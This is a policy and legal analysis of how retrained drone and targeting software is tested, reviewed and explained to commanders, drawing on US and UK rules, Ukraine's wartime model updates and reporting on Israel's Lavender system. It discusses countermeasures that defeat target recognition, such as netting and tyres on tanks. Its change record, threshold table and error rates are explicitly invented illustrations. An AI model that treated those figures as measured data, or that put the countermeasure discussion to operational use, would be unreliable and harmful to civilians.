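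The objection is therefore a good reason to send crews fewer and more specific notices, but not to hide changes from them. The state can log every change in the change record and interrupt crews only for those that call for a briefing or practice. Its testers, rather than the supplier, should decide which ones do. Before an attack, the commander then also needs to ask whether the crew has completed the preparation the current version requires. If it has not, and the operator can restore the version the crew knows, the older software may be safer that day, provided it still works in current field conditions.

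## American and British rules on testing, recording and explaining changes

A crew can be briefed on a new error only if somebody has looked for it and recorded it. The United States and the United Kingdom have both published rules that require much of this work. Because these rules are policies rather than treaty duties, breaking them does not in itself break humanitarian law, and the government that wrote them can rewrite or waive them. Article 36 also binds the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

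The policies still affect the commander's legal position because Article 57 requires her to do what is feasible. If a policy makes testers measure and record a weapon's errors, she can feasibly ask for the results.

### Testing a weapon again after a change

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 directive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) did not consider the changes radical. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

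After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to make sure it has not weakened "critical safety features". The 2012 directive specified a regression test. The 2023 text instead requires the best means and methods the department has, automated where feasible. A tester could arguably meet the 2023 requirement with new simulations, without repeating the old tests.

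The tests must also identify any new "operating states". The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. An attack drone might have separate states for searching, tracking, striking and returning. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's realistic testing, can require testers to examine each new or revised state separately. Changes to the "state transition matrix", a table of how the system can move from one state to another, may require them to retest the whole weapon.

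These terms suit conventional software better than retrained software. If engineers enable the drone to land and wait beside a road, they add a state. The winter retraining described earlier added none, because the drones still search, track and strike, but it raised the chance that a drone moves from searching to striking when it encounters a civilian vehicle from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. That change would appear in a matrix that records how likely each move is, but not in one that records only which moves are possible. The directive's definition refers to a system's "ability" to change states, which fits a matrix of possible moves slightly better.

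The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, takes a broader view, giving machine learning as an example of something that could change a weapon's operating state and require retesting. The directive itself does not mention machine learning.

Retraining changes the system, so both readings require some testing, but they differ on how much. The general duty protects critical safety features, which the directive does not define. A timer that ends the drone's search is clearly one. The ability to avoid attacking tractors should be another, because the directive aims to prevent unintended engagements, which include force against objects that commanders did not mean to target. But a supplier who read the term narrowly could confirm that the timer and the limits on the search area were intact, then approve an update that triples the strikes on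 civilian vehicles.

The directive also requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests, so it covers drift. When the enemy began to use white netting, somebody should have asked whether the October results still held, even before the supplier retrained anything.

The directive is harder to apply to a weapon that learns in use, because it does not specify whether a change the weapon makes to itself counts as a change to the system. If it does, testers face the same difficulty as legal reviewers when a weapon changes after every shot.

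### When senior officials must approve again

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version and the earlier approval does not cover the difference.

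The winter update affects at least two of these, because the supplier changed the target-recognition algorithm to defeat a new countermeasure. Whether the drones need fresh approval depends on how officials worded the original approval. An approval for "military vehicles in open country" would probably still cover them, but one for "uncovered military vehicles" would not. A service that expects frequent updates therefore has reason to ask for broad wording at the start. The service is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial, although it can ask a working group of officials for advice.

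Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against missile attack. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and displays.

A change in settings or doctrine can end an exemption. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The directive makes combatant commanders, who head the largest American commands, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that would end its exemption without the required approval.

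The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent need. The waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing after a change. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### When a legal opinion no longer covers the weapon

For legal reviews, Directive 3000.09 relies on Directive 2311.01, which sets up the department's law of war programme. The services must review the intended acquisition, procurement or "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum size for a modification. Army Regulation 27-53, which governs the Army's reviews, sets a higher threshold. According to the Lieber Institute, it requires a review when a modification substantially changes the weapon's intended use or expected effects.

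The drones' intended use is the same as in October. Whether their expected effects have changed depends on what "effects" means. Lawyers who review a new bullet ask what it does to a body, and in that sense the drones' effects are unchanged, because the warhead is the same. If the term also covers whom the weapon is likely to hit, three times as many strikes on civilian vehicles is a substantial change. The broader meaning makes more sense for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because under the narrower one retraining could hardly ever require a new review.

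Reviewers could avoid much of this argument by writing the threshold into the opinion. In the October opinion, they could have named the version covered and stated that they assumed a false-alarm rate of no more than 1.5 per cent. An engineer who measured 3 per cent in a new version would then know that it needed a lawyer's attention, without having to decide what counts as substantial.

### What operators and commanders must be able to understand

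The Department of Defense's directive requires a weapon's display to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The display must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display might have helped the Patriot tactical director in 2003.

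However, "status" is a loose term, and the directive does not expressly require a display to show the software version or whether testers have examined it. At Dhahran, a display of the hours since the last restart would have met the wording, but it would not have shown the crew how many hours were too many.

The 2023 text also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, says this requirement is new and links it to deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The relevant personnel may well be engineers, since few commanders could audit a training set, and doing so would take them more than an hour.

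The rules on training explicitly require the services to set up and periodically review training and doctrine so that commanders, as well as operators, understand what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions. A yearly review would count as periodic, but it would not help a commander understand new software installed on their drones two days earlier.

Combatant commanders must also use each weapon in a way consistent with its testing, operator training and approval. They can comply only if somebody on their staff knows whether the tests and training covered the current version. Commanders should ask about changes before an attack, and this duty is the closest the directive comes to requiring it. The duty formally belongs to a few very senior officers. A captain who orders a strike is bound by a more general rule that anyone who authorises the use of such a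 weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

### American policy in 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days.

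The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, a supplier could no longer make silent updates, such as retraining the drones and telling the government only afterwards. But word of a change may not get beyond a contracts office, and a supplier can still argue that its change was not material.

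It is uncertain whether the revision will keep the testing rules. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive should apply to software that selects targets and commands weapons as well as to the weapons themselves. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill with uncertain prospects and a sparser House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

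The people who apply the rules have also changed. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational testing office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The testing rules remained in force, but under the directive this office decides how far testers must examine a new operating state, and it now has fewer people to look at each update. Earlier that year Hegseth had removed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The removals did not change the rules on legal review, and their effect on individual reviews is hard to judge because the services seldom publish the reviews.

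A new organisation may soon buy and update many of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a command for drones and robots to begin work by October 2027, with acquisition powers like those of a military service if Congress agrees. The 2023 directive assigns testing and training to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command develops its own weapons, the revised directive should give it the same duties. Otherwise, it will be unclear who must test an update.

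The United States has also promoted similar standards abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of November 2023. Unlike the directive, the Declaration expressly mentions self-learning and continuously updating systems. It provides that states should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that these systems' critical safety features have not deteriorated. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than a test before use, because it may reveal a fault only after the fault has affected the weapon's behavior.

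Under the Declaration, states should also train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. This includes a commander who approves a strike by such a system. The Declaration is not legally binding. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still cited the November 2024 count of 58 endorsing states. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI but did not mention the Declaration, so the United States has apparently not withdrawn its support.

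### Britain's policy on dependable AI

British policy is broader. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, from personnel software to autonomous weapons. It lists software that recognises objects in surveillance footage and software that supports decisions, so it clearly covers the vehicle-finding software that the September commander received. The American directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it might not apply if that software ran on a surveillance drone and only passed its results to a human planner.

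Responsibility starts with the heads of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army, who must issue direction on developing and using AI and ensure that the commanding officers and managers to whom they delegate are competent and adequately resourced. Each organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. The UK Defence Journal reports that all the major organisations had appointed one by the time of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers do not order attacks, and their appointment does not relieve a commander of any duty under Article 57.

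The policy recognises that autonomous systems may change their own actions without human intervention. One of its five principles requires those responsible for a system to proactively reduce the risk of unexpected harm, including harm that arises as systems "learn, change or are redeployed". The principle covers learning in use, retraining, and moving a system to a place unlike the one where developers trained it. It does not set an interval between tests or a limit on how far a system may change, so the people who own the risk have to judge, throughout the system's life, whether the evidence supports relying on it.

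JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice, which affects what a British commander in the September case could rely on.

| Requirement in JSP 936 | Wording |
|---|---|
| Label an image or document to show that AI helped to produce it | Must |
| Tell relevant people about controls that keep the system's use lawful | Must |
| Identify the conditions in which a digital system is designed to work | Should |
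| For high-risk products, give the person who owns the risk of a decision information on how developers built and tested the AI | Should |
| Identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator | Should |
| Produce and keep documentation, in line with existing software policy | Should |

The commander would learn that AI had marked the vehicles. She would also learn of any legal limits on its use if she counts as a relevant person, as she clearly seems to. Telling her about the June and August versions would fall mainly under the recommendations, but if a software change made a new legal limit necessary, the ministry would have to tell her about that limit.

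The ministry describes the policy as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the policy's requirements and the practical challenges of implementing them. The policy's second part contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but *Supporting Resources*, a guide for teams that develop military AI, notes that the public cannot obtain it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how a particular British system meets the policy.

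### A card for the system and a record for the change

The tools that the ministry has distributed internally include a template for a model card, a short document that sets out what a trained program is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has proposed a card for defence that describes the whole system. This is more useful to a commander, because a change to the marking threshold alone would require an update to a system card that listed the settings, but not to a model card.

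A system card for the drones could state their purpose, current version and settings, test conditions, known errors, whether they can learn in use, and whom to call about a fault. The card would go with the drones when another unit borrowed them. But it describes the system at one moment, and a crew that already knows the October version mostly needs to know what has changed since.

Those belong in a change record. The table shows an invented record for the winter update. Version 1.4 is the October software, and version 1.5 is the retrained version.

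| Field | Entry | Engineer | Legal reviewer | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.5 replaced 1.4 on all 80 drones on 14 January | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | 1.4 missed vehicles under white netting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People responsible | Supplier's lead engineer, ministry's test officer | Yes | Yes | A number to call |
| Training data | 31,000 winter images from two border districts | In full | Sources and gaps | No |
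| Parts changed | Target recognition retrained, flight control untouched | In full | Summary | No |
| Settings | Marking threshold still 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Only if changed |
| Learning in use | Off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test conditions | Daylight, lying snow, open farmland. Not tested at night or in towns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detection under netting | Up from 60 to 95 per cent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
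| False alarms | Up from 20 to 60 among 2,000 civilian vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression test | 52 of the 1,980 civilian vehicles that 1.4 left alone are now false alarms | Every image | Summary | No |
| Worst new error | 12 of 60 snow-covered tractors marked as gun carriers, against 1 before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal decision | Daylight and open farmland only, at least 300 metres from farm buildings | Yes | Full opinion | Conditions only |
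| Crew preparation | Briefing on tractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Way back | Operator can restore 1.4 on all drones in 20 minutes | Yes | No | Yes |

The engineer needs enough detail to repeat the tests and find the cause of the errors. In the regression test, the update corrected 12 of the old version's 20 false alarms and introduced 52 new ones. An engineer who looks at those 52 images might notice that most show a warm engine under snow.

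The legal reviewer needs to know the test results and the gaps in the evidence. If the two border districts have no school buses, the record should state that nobody knows how version 1.5 treats them. The reviewer can then exclude roads near schools or ask for more tests. A form that records only what testers found would omit this gap.

The commander's part would fit in a short message:

> Version 1.5, installed on 14 January, can again find vehicles under white netting. In tests it marked three times as many civilian vehicles as version 1.4, including about one in five snow-covered tractors. It may be used only in daylight, on open farmland, and at least 300 metres from farm buildings. Learning is off. The operator can restore version 1.4 in 20 minutes.

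The "one in five" estimate comes from a test with only 60 tractors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to one in three. A cautious ministry would also give the commander the one-in-three figure, because she may have to decide whether to attack a road with tractors on it.

The record can also satisfy several existing policies at once. Its test results are evidence for the checks the American directive requires after a change, and its legal conditions are the kind of controls British policy requires the ministry to communicate. The military unit should keep its own copy so that it does not depend on the supplier's.

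### What logs can prove

An event log records details of a system's use, such as the version running, the time and place, the images it received, the scores it gave and the buttons the operator pressed. Logs are most useful to investigators, as the Tornado's data recorder was to the British inquiry.

If one of the drones destroyed a farmer's tractor, the log might show that version 1.5 was running, that it gave the tractor a score of 0.93, and that the tractor was inside the permitted area. The change record would show that the ministry had known about the error since 14 January, and the message system would show when the commander's headquarters opened the notice. If the notice arrived after the launch, the failure would be the state's. If the headquarters opened it an hour before the launch, investigators would ask the commander why she attacked a road used by tractors.

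They could not tell from the logs whether she had read the notice herself or understood it, because the logs could show only that somebody had pressed the button marked "acknowledged". They also could not learn what a scout had told her over an unrecorded radio.

If the drone sent its images back, engineers can run them through version 1.4 and see whether the older software would have attacked the tractor. This works because neither version changes during use. For a weapon that learns in use, they would need a copy of its learned values from just before the strike.

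An attack drone also destroys its log when it explodes, unless it has already transmitted the log. This loss is most likely where communications are poor or blocked, and the Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they could operate in those conditions. Designers could have the drone send a few essential facts before it strikes, such as its version, position and score, and send images only when the connection is good. The times in the log will also be wrong if the clock that supplied them was wrong.

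Logs are much less helpful before an attack. Version 1.5 has run for only two days, and the log from version 1.4 may no longer apply. A short record is weak evidence even if it contains no errors. If version 1.5 wrongly marks 3 per cent of civilian vehicles, it has a 22 per cent chance of assessing 50 of them without a mistake. The crew would need about 300 civilian vehicles without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, and a supplier that issues a version every week may replace the software before then.

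If a drone mistakes a tractor for a gun carrier and strikes it, the drone logs a successful attack on a gun carrier. The entry looks the same as a correct one until somebody compares it with a scout's report or later footage, so a log may show no errors only because nobody has checked it.

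## Drone targeting models retrained during the war in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies retrain the software in attack drones during the war because the Russian army keeps changing how its vehicles look. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is the fullest public account. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Kyiv according to Breaking Defense (2025), based it on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers.

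Most of these are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, so newer drones carry tracking software for the final approach. The pilot picks a target and flips a switch, and the software follows the target and steers the drone into it. Some products also have recognition software, which finds vehicles in the video by itself and draws boxes around them. Retraining matters most for recognition software, because it has to identify objects such as tanks by their appearance.

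A pilot who picks out a tank by eye has some check on the software, but the software can also detect targets the pilot can't see. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda (2026) quotes a user who says "you may not even see this target" when the AI detects it from a kilometre away and draws a box around it. A user who can't see the target depends on whichever version of the software is running.

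The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that people still had to modify and train drone targeting models for new environments. The models are therefore frozen during use and change only when people replace them with new versions.

### Where the training data come from

Companies train their models on video from their own operations, images from social media and footage from the defence ministry. The ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 as volunteers who trained models on video from fixed cameras beside main roads. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, their columns stopped passing the cameras and the models became less useful, an example of drift. The team moved to drone footage and wrote labelling rules that cover factors such as resolution and season.

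It also built a validation set of images kept out of training. For a model that detects a particular tank, the set includes images of that tank in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone netting. CSIS reports that the set helps the team assess false positives. If the team runs each new version of a model on the set, it works as a regression test.

In March 2026 Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov opened the data to partner companies while keeping it under the ministry's control, DroneXL (2026) reported. By September up to 12 British companies could train models on 5 million frames of combat video inside the ministry's protected system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). Because this training happens on its own platform, the ministry could record who trained each version and on which images, which would provide much of the information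 needed for a change record.

Some models come from outside this platform. ZIR, a Ukrainian company that sells a recognition kit, told CSIS that it trained its model on open-source data.

### How new versions reach the crews

Much of what CSIS reports about updates comes from the companies that sell the software. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) gives crews legal guidelines and checklists, which two lawyers from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces helped to write. It does not record how far crews follow them. The table separates the kinds of evidence.

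| Question | Documented | Suppliers or officials claim | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do models change? | The ministry lets approved companies train on its data | Engineers retrain often to keep up with decoys and camouflage | The interval between versions of any drone model |
| Who installs them? | Recognition software comes in modules that fit many makes of drone | Fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone takes weeks | Whether the supplier, a depot or the crew installs an update |
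| What do crews learn? | Under the guidelines, crews should check before launch that the software works | Pilots learn the AI functions in 30 minutes to a day | Whether crews hear what a new version does differently |

CSIS's account gives a firm interval only for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then upgrades all the stations remotely. No public source establishes that new versions of drone software are released weekly, though this is plausible.

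An FPV attack drone usually destroys itself, so a crew may never install an update. New software could instead arrive inside new drones, and one crate could hold drones that look the same but run different versions. The guidelines advise units to log the date, place, target, munitions and results of each mission, but do not mention the software version. Adding it would take a few characters and would let investigators see whether errors cluster in one version.

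CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An industry critic, Goncharuk, told Euromaidan Press that AI-based targeting "often failed to handle edge cases" and that Russia's fibre-optic drones worked far better. Both may be right, since software can follow a tank well on an open road and lose it among trees. But a strike rate only counts drones that reach the chosen target, and the suppliers have not published how often their recognition software marks a civilian lorry as a target. ZIR could measure this, because its model has separate categories for civilian cars, minivans and trucks.

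At least one supplier, DevDroid, withholds a function because it does not think the system is ready. The company makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people. Its representative says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that the guns have no automatic fire because the AI might fail to distinguish Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones. The company wants more feedback from ground forces before adding it.

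### Ukraine's legal review of weapons

The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) explains that Article 36 binds both Ukraine and Russia. In the first year of the full-scale war, front-line units modified commercial drones to drop grenades and shared the designs in chat groups, "with little oversight" according to a report the article quotes.

The government has since given the subject more attention. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2024) devoted a short chapter of its voluntary report on humanitarian law to the legal assessment of weapons under Article 36. The Geneva Call guidelines (2025) recommend that each autonomous system undergo technical certification, an Article 36 review and a check of its emergency stop before combat use. Article 36 already obliges Ukraine to review new weapons, but the guidelines do not address whether a retrained version needs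 another review. There appears to be no published review of a retrained drone model, though states seldom publish weapons reviews.

Ukraine's procurement rules are easier to trace, and they favour speed. In peacetime the full cycle of tests can take years. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains that in wartime the armed forces may use weapons that have not completed the cycle, though the weapons still need official confirmation of compliance. In November 2023 the government cut the time for admitting new weapons to 20 days. The ministry's *Codification of military equipment samples* lists five documents that a manufacturer files to enter a weapon in the military supply catalogue. They cover the weapon's description, testing and technical design. None is a legal review, although the ministry could carry one out separately.

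The law firm Asters describes another procedure, which lets the ministry buy new products for experimental combat use before they enter the catalogue. A crew that receives such a product is helping to test it. The commander should know that the system is at this learning stage, because an experimental drone has a shorter test record than one that has been through the full cycle.

### Tyres on tanks

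In May 2025 a symposium of lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that the other side's sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army lawyers, describe the scenario in an article for the Lieber Institute and think armies may have to update weapons that use such sensors within hours.

Until someone fixes the software, the direct harm is mostly military, because the drones fail to find tanks. The fix creates a new danger to civilians. Waiting is also risky, because a commander whose drones cannot find the tanks may use artillery instead, which could kill more people. Crews whose pilots choose targets by eye can keep attacking in the meantime, as long as the tracking software still works.

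To fix the problem, engineers would collect video of tanks with tyres on them, label it and retrain the model. If every vehicle carrying tyres in the new images is a tank, the model may learn that tyres are a strong sign of a tank. It would then pass any test made up only of tanks, but it might also mark a lorry taking old tyres to a dump, or a farm trailer carrying tyres to hold down silage sheets. Engineers could prevent much of this by adding pictures of such lorries and trailers, but they may not find any in a few hours.

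In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that repeatedly tuning a model for one narrow setting can make it worse in others, and that the failures may be hard to detect.

Someone in the unit would have to check that the fix had not made the software mark civilian lorries as tanks. The unit's lawyer can ask for this check but probably cannot carry it out. Crews and technicians could do part of it. Suppose the new version marks 30 per cent of tyre-carrying lorries as tanks. If the unit has video of 400 civilian lorries but only two carry tyres, there is a 49 per cent chance that the software will get both right and the test will miss the problem. In an afternoon, the unit could borrow nine different lorries, load them with tyres and film them from a drone, which would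 give it a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one marked as a tank.

A staged test like this finds only errors that someone already suspects. To find others, the unit needs a large set of labelled images, like the Avengers validation set, with many civilian vehicles. Running the software on 20,000 images at 30 a second takes about 11 minutes. Most of the work is collecting and labelling the images, which a ministry can do months ahead. A unit with a good connection could then send its fix to a central test team and get the results within an hour.

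### Three ways to review a fix faster

McKee and Colclough argue that the US Army's central review office cannot keep pace with changes like this, and they make three proposals.

The first is to let unit lawyers carry out an initial review, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. The Lieber Institute's 2023 article proposes a similar arrangement for weapons that soldiers modify in the field, in which a lawyer near the front decides whether a change needs a full review at the national level. A unit lawyer can hear about the tyre fix the same day and knows what traffic uses the road. But if final approval takes three weeks and versions change weekly, the supplier will have replaced the fix before approval arrives, so only the unit lawyer's review could affect its use. That lawyer also advises the commander who wants the tanks destroyed and depends on the engineers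 who wrote the fix. The arrangement could work if the lawyer can refuse any version that comes without test results on civilian vehicles.

The second proposal delegates some reviews to theatre headquarters, which are in charge of a whole region of the war, and defines a "substantial" change more strictly. A theatre headquarters is large enough to put a test team beside its lawyers. It can also compare the fixes that brigades write, and could send the best version to everyone. If eight brigades each use their own fix, a commander who borrows drones from a neighbour gets software that the crew has never used.

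McKee and Colclough do not settle when retraining on a new enemy tactic counts as substantial. The test in the 2023 article is whether a weapon's mission, purpose or performance has changed significantly. The tyre fix doesn't change the mission or purpose, so the answer depends on performance, which should include mistakes about civilians. A workable rule might require a new review if the false-alarm rate for any type of civilian vehicle rises by more than one percentage point.

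The rule should also cover changes of hardware. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, says in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that the company's software moves easily from FPV drones to fixed-wing aircraft and missiles. The program might stay the same while the camera's view, the speed and the warhead change.

The third proposal is a faster central board that sets priorities and uses AI to screen requests. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, knew of no backlog during those years, according to the 2023 article. Software could create one. DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* reports that dozens of AI-based systems are in use at the front. If 40 of them received a new version every month, the board would face 480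 versions a year, or about two every working day. It could cope only by screening out most of them. If the screening relied on suppliers' descriptions, the tyre fix might pass as a minor change to tank recognition.

The theatre level looks like the best place for most of these decisions because lawyers and testers can work together there and still answer the same day. A faster board would help with the few changes that need a full review.

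### Reviewing the base system once

A possible reply is that most fixes need no full review of their own. Lawyers could review the base system once and set limits on later changes in the field. McKee and Colclough include a version of this in their second proposal, with each modification checked in theatre. The limits might allow training on new pictures of approved target types, but forbid adding new types, lowering the threshold for marking a target or removing the pilot's confirmation. A fix that helps the model recognise tanks with tyres on them would be allowed, because the type of target is the same.

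A targeting model uses many of the same parameters to recognise tanks and to rule out lorries. Engineers could follow every rule about what they may alter, adding only pictures of tanks to the training data, and still change how the model treats lorries. Limits on retraining therefore have to include test results as well as those rules.

Engineers could also leave the approved model untouched and add a small second model that looks only for tanks with tyres. CSIS reports that Ukrainian teams already favour several small specialised models over one large one for analysing drone footage. If the approved model wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and the added one wrongly marks 2 per cent, together they wrongly mark at most 3 per cent, and every new false alarm comes from the added model. The screen could show the added model's boxes in another colour, and the pilot could switch that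 model off. The cheap chips on FPV drones may not have room for a second model. Where they do, reviewing the base model once and testing each addition seems a good way to handle most urgent fixes.

### What a crew commander can know

A drone crew commander who decides what to attack has the duties set out in Article 57. Even if versions change every week, that commander can realistically know before a mission which version each drone carries, why the supplier changed it, whether it passed a test on civilian vehicles and whether it is still experimental. All of this fits on a label or in a short message, if the state provides it.

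The crew can also look at the object the software has drawn a box around. Under the Geneva Call guidelines, at least two independent sources should confirm a target where feasible. The pilot and the software do not count as two independent sources because they use the same camera. If the target is too far away for the pilot to see, a second source would be another drone, a scout or an intelligence report.

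One crew does not fly enough in a week to establish the new version's false-alarm rate. If its drones pass 20 civilian vehicles a day, they pass 140 in a week. A commander who treats four false alarms as a warning would still have a 40 per cent chance of missing a rise in the rate from 1 to 3 per cent.

Twenty crews would together see 2,800 civilian vehicles in that week. If they reported every false box to the same headquarters, it could expect 28 reports at the old rate and 84 at the new one, and would probably notice the difference within two or three days. It could then warn every crew or withdraw the version. Until crews have such a reporting and warning system, a commander with a new version should treat a box around something the pilot cannot see as a reason to look closer, and should not attack based on the box alone.

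## Targeting software that advises: Lavender, Maven and language models

Recognition software draws a box around a vehicle, and a drone pilot decides whether to attack it. Headquarters use decision-support systems in a similar way, to recommend or rank targets for a human to decide on. These systems do not fire anything, and the person who approves a strike can reject their advice. A commander can know less about them than about an autonomous weapon only if somebody checks the advice against evidence that did not come from the software.

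### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

The best-known case comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, described a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The army trained Lavender on data about known members, and the program gave high ratings to people with similar characteristics. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The source did not consider these people militants, and thought including them made the program more likely to mark civilians whose phone use resembled theirs.

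At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. According to the sources, the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure the person was a man. The people Lavender was known to have marked wrongly included militants' relatives, police officers and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

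The army also changed the threshold for marking a person. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, he said, the system marked 37,000 people, but the number depended on where the army set the threshold.

The Israeli military denies much of this. It told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military used no AI that identified militants or tried to predict who was one. It also said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently.

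In a Washington Post investigation published 14 months into the war, three people familiar with the systems said Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any. But the Post also reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation, so the 20-second check may not apply to every unit.

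Outsiders cannot tell how many strikes relied on Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed it along with three other Israeli tools, and acknowledges in its release *Gaza* that nobody has been able to document when and where the army used them. The later figure reported in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* covers all deaths, including those of bystanders in strikes on correctly identified militants and those in strikes unrelated to Lavender, so it is not the system's error rate.

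### How a lower threshold changes the list

Suppose a program like the one the officers described marks everyone who scores 90 or more. This gives 10,000 names, of which 10 per cent are wrong. The army wants more targets, so an officer lowers the threshold to 80. The figures in the table are invented, except that the first column matches the reported result of the accuracy check.

| | Threshold of 90 | Added by lowering it to 80 | Threshold of 80 |
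|---|---|---|---|
| People marked | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Militants | 9,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Other people | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Share wrongly marked | 10% | 40% | 25% |

Lowering the threshold has doubled the list and increased the number of people wrongly marked fivefold. The added names are more likely to be wrong than the original ones because a lower score means weaker evidence. The threshold is part of the system's state, but lowering it doesn't change the version number, so a commander who knows only the version could be badly wrong about the error rate.

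The old accuracy check doesn't reveal the problem either. A random sample of 300 names would measure the error rate at the threshold of 90 to within about three percentage points, but it contains nobody who scored between 80 and 89. Analysts could detect the problem by checking only 20 of the added names, chosen at random. They should find about eight errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer is below 1 in 250. Even at five hours a name, this would take 100 hours, or one long day for a team of 12.

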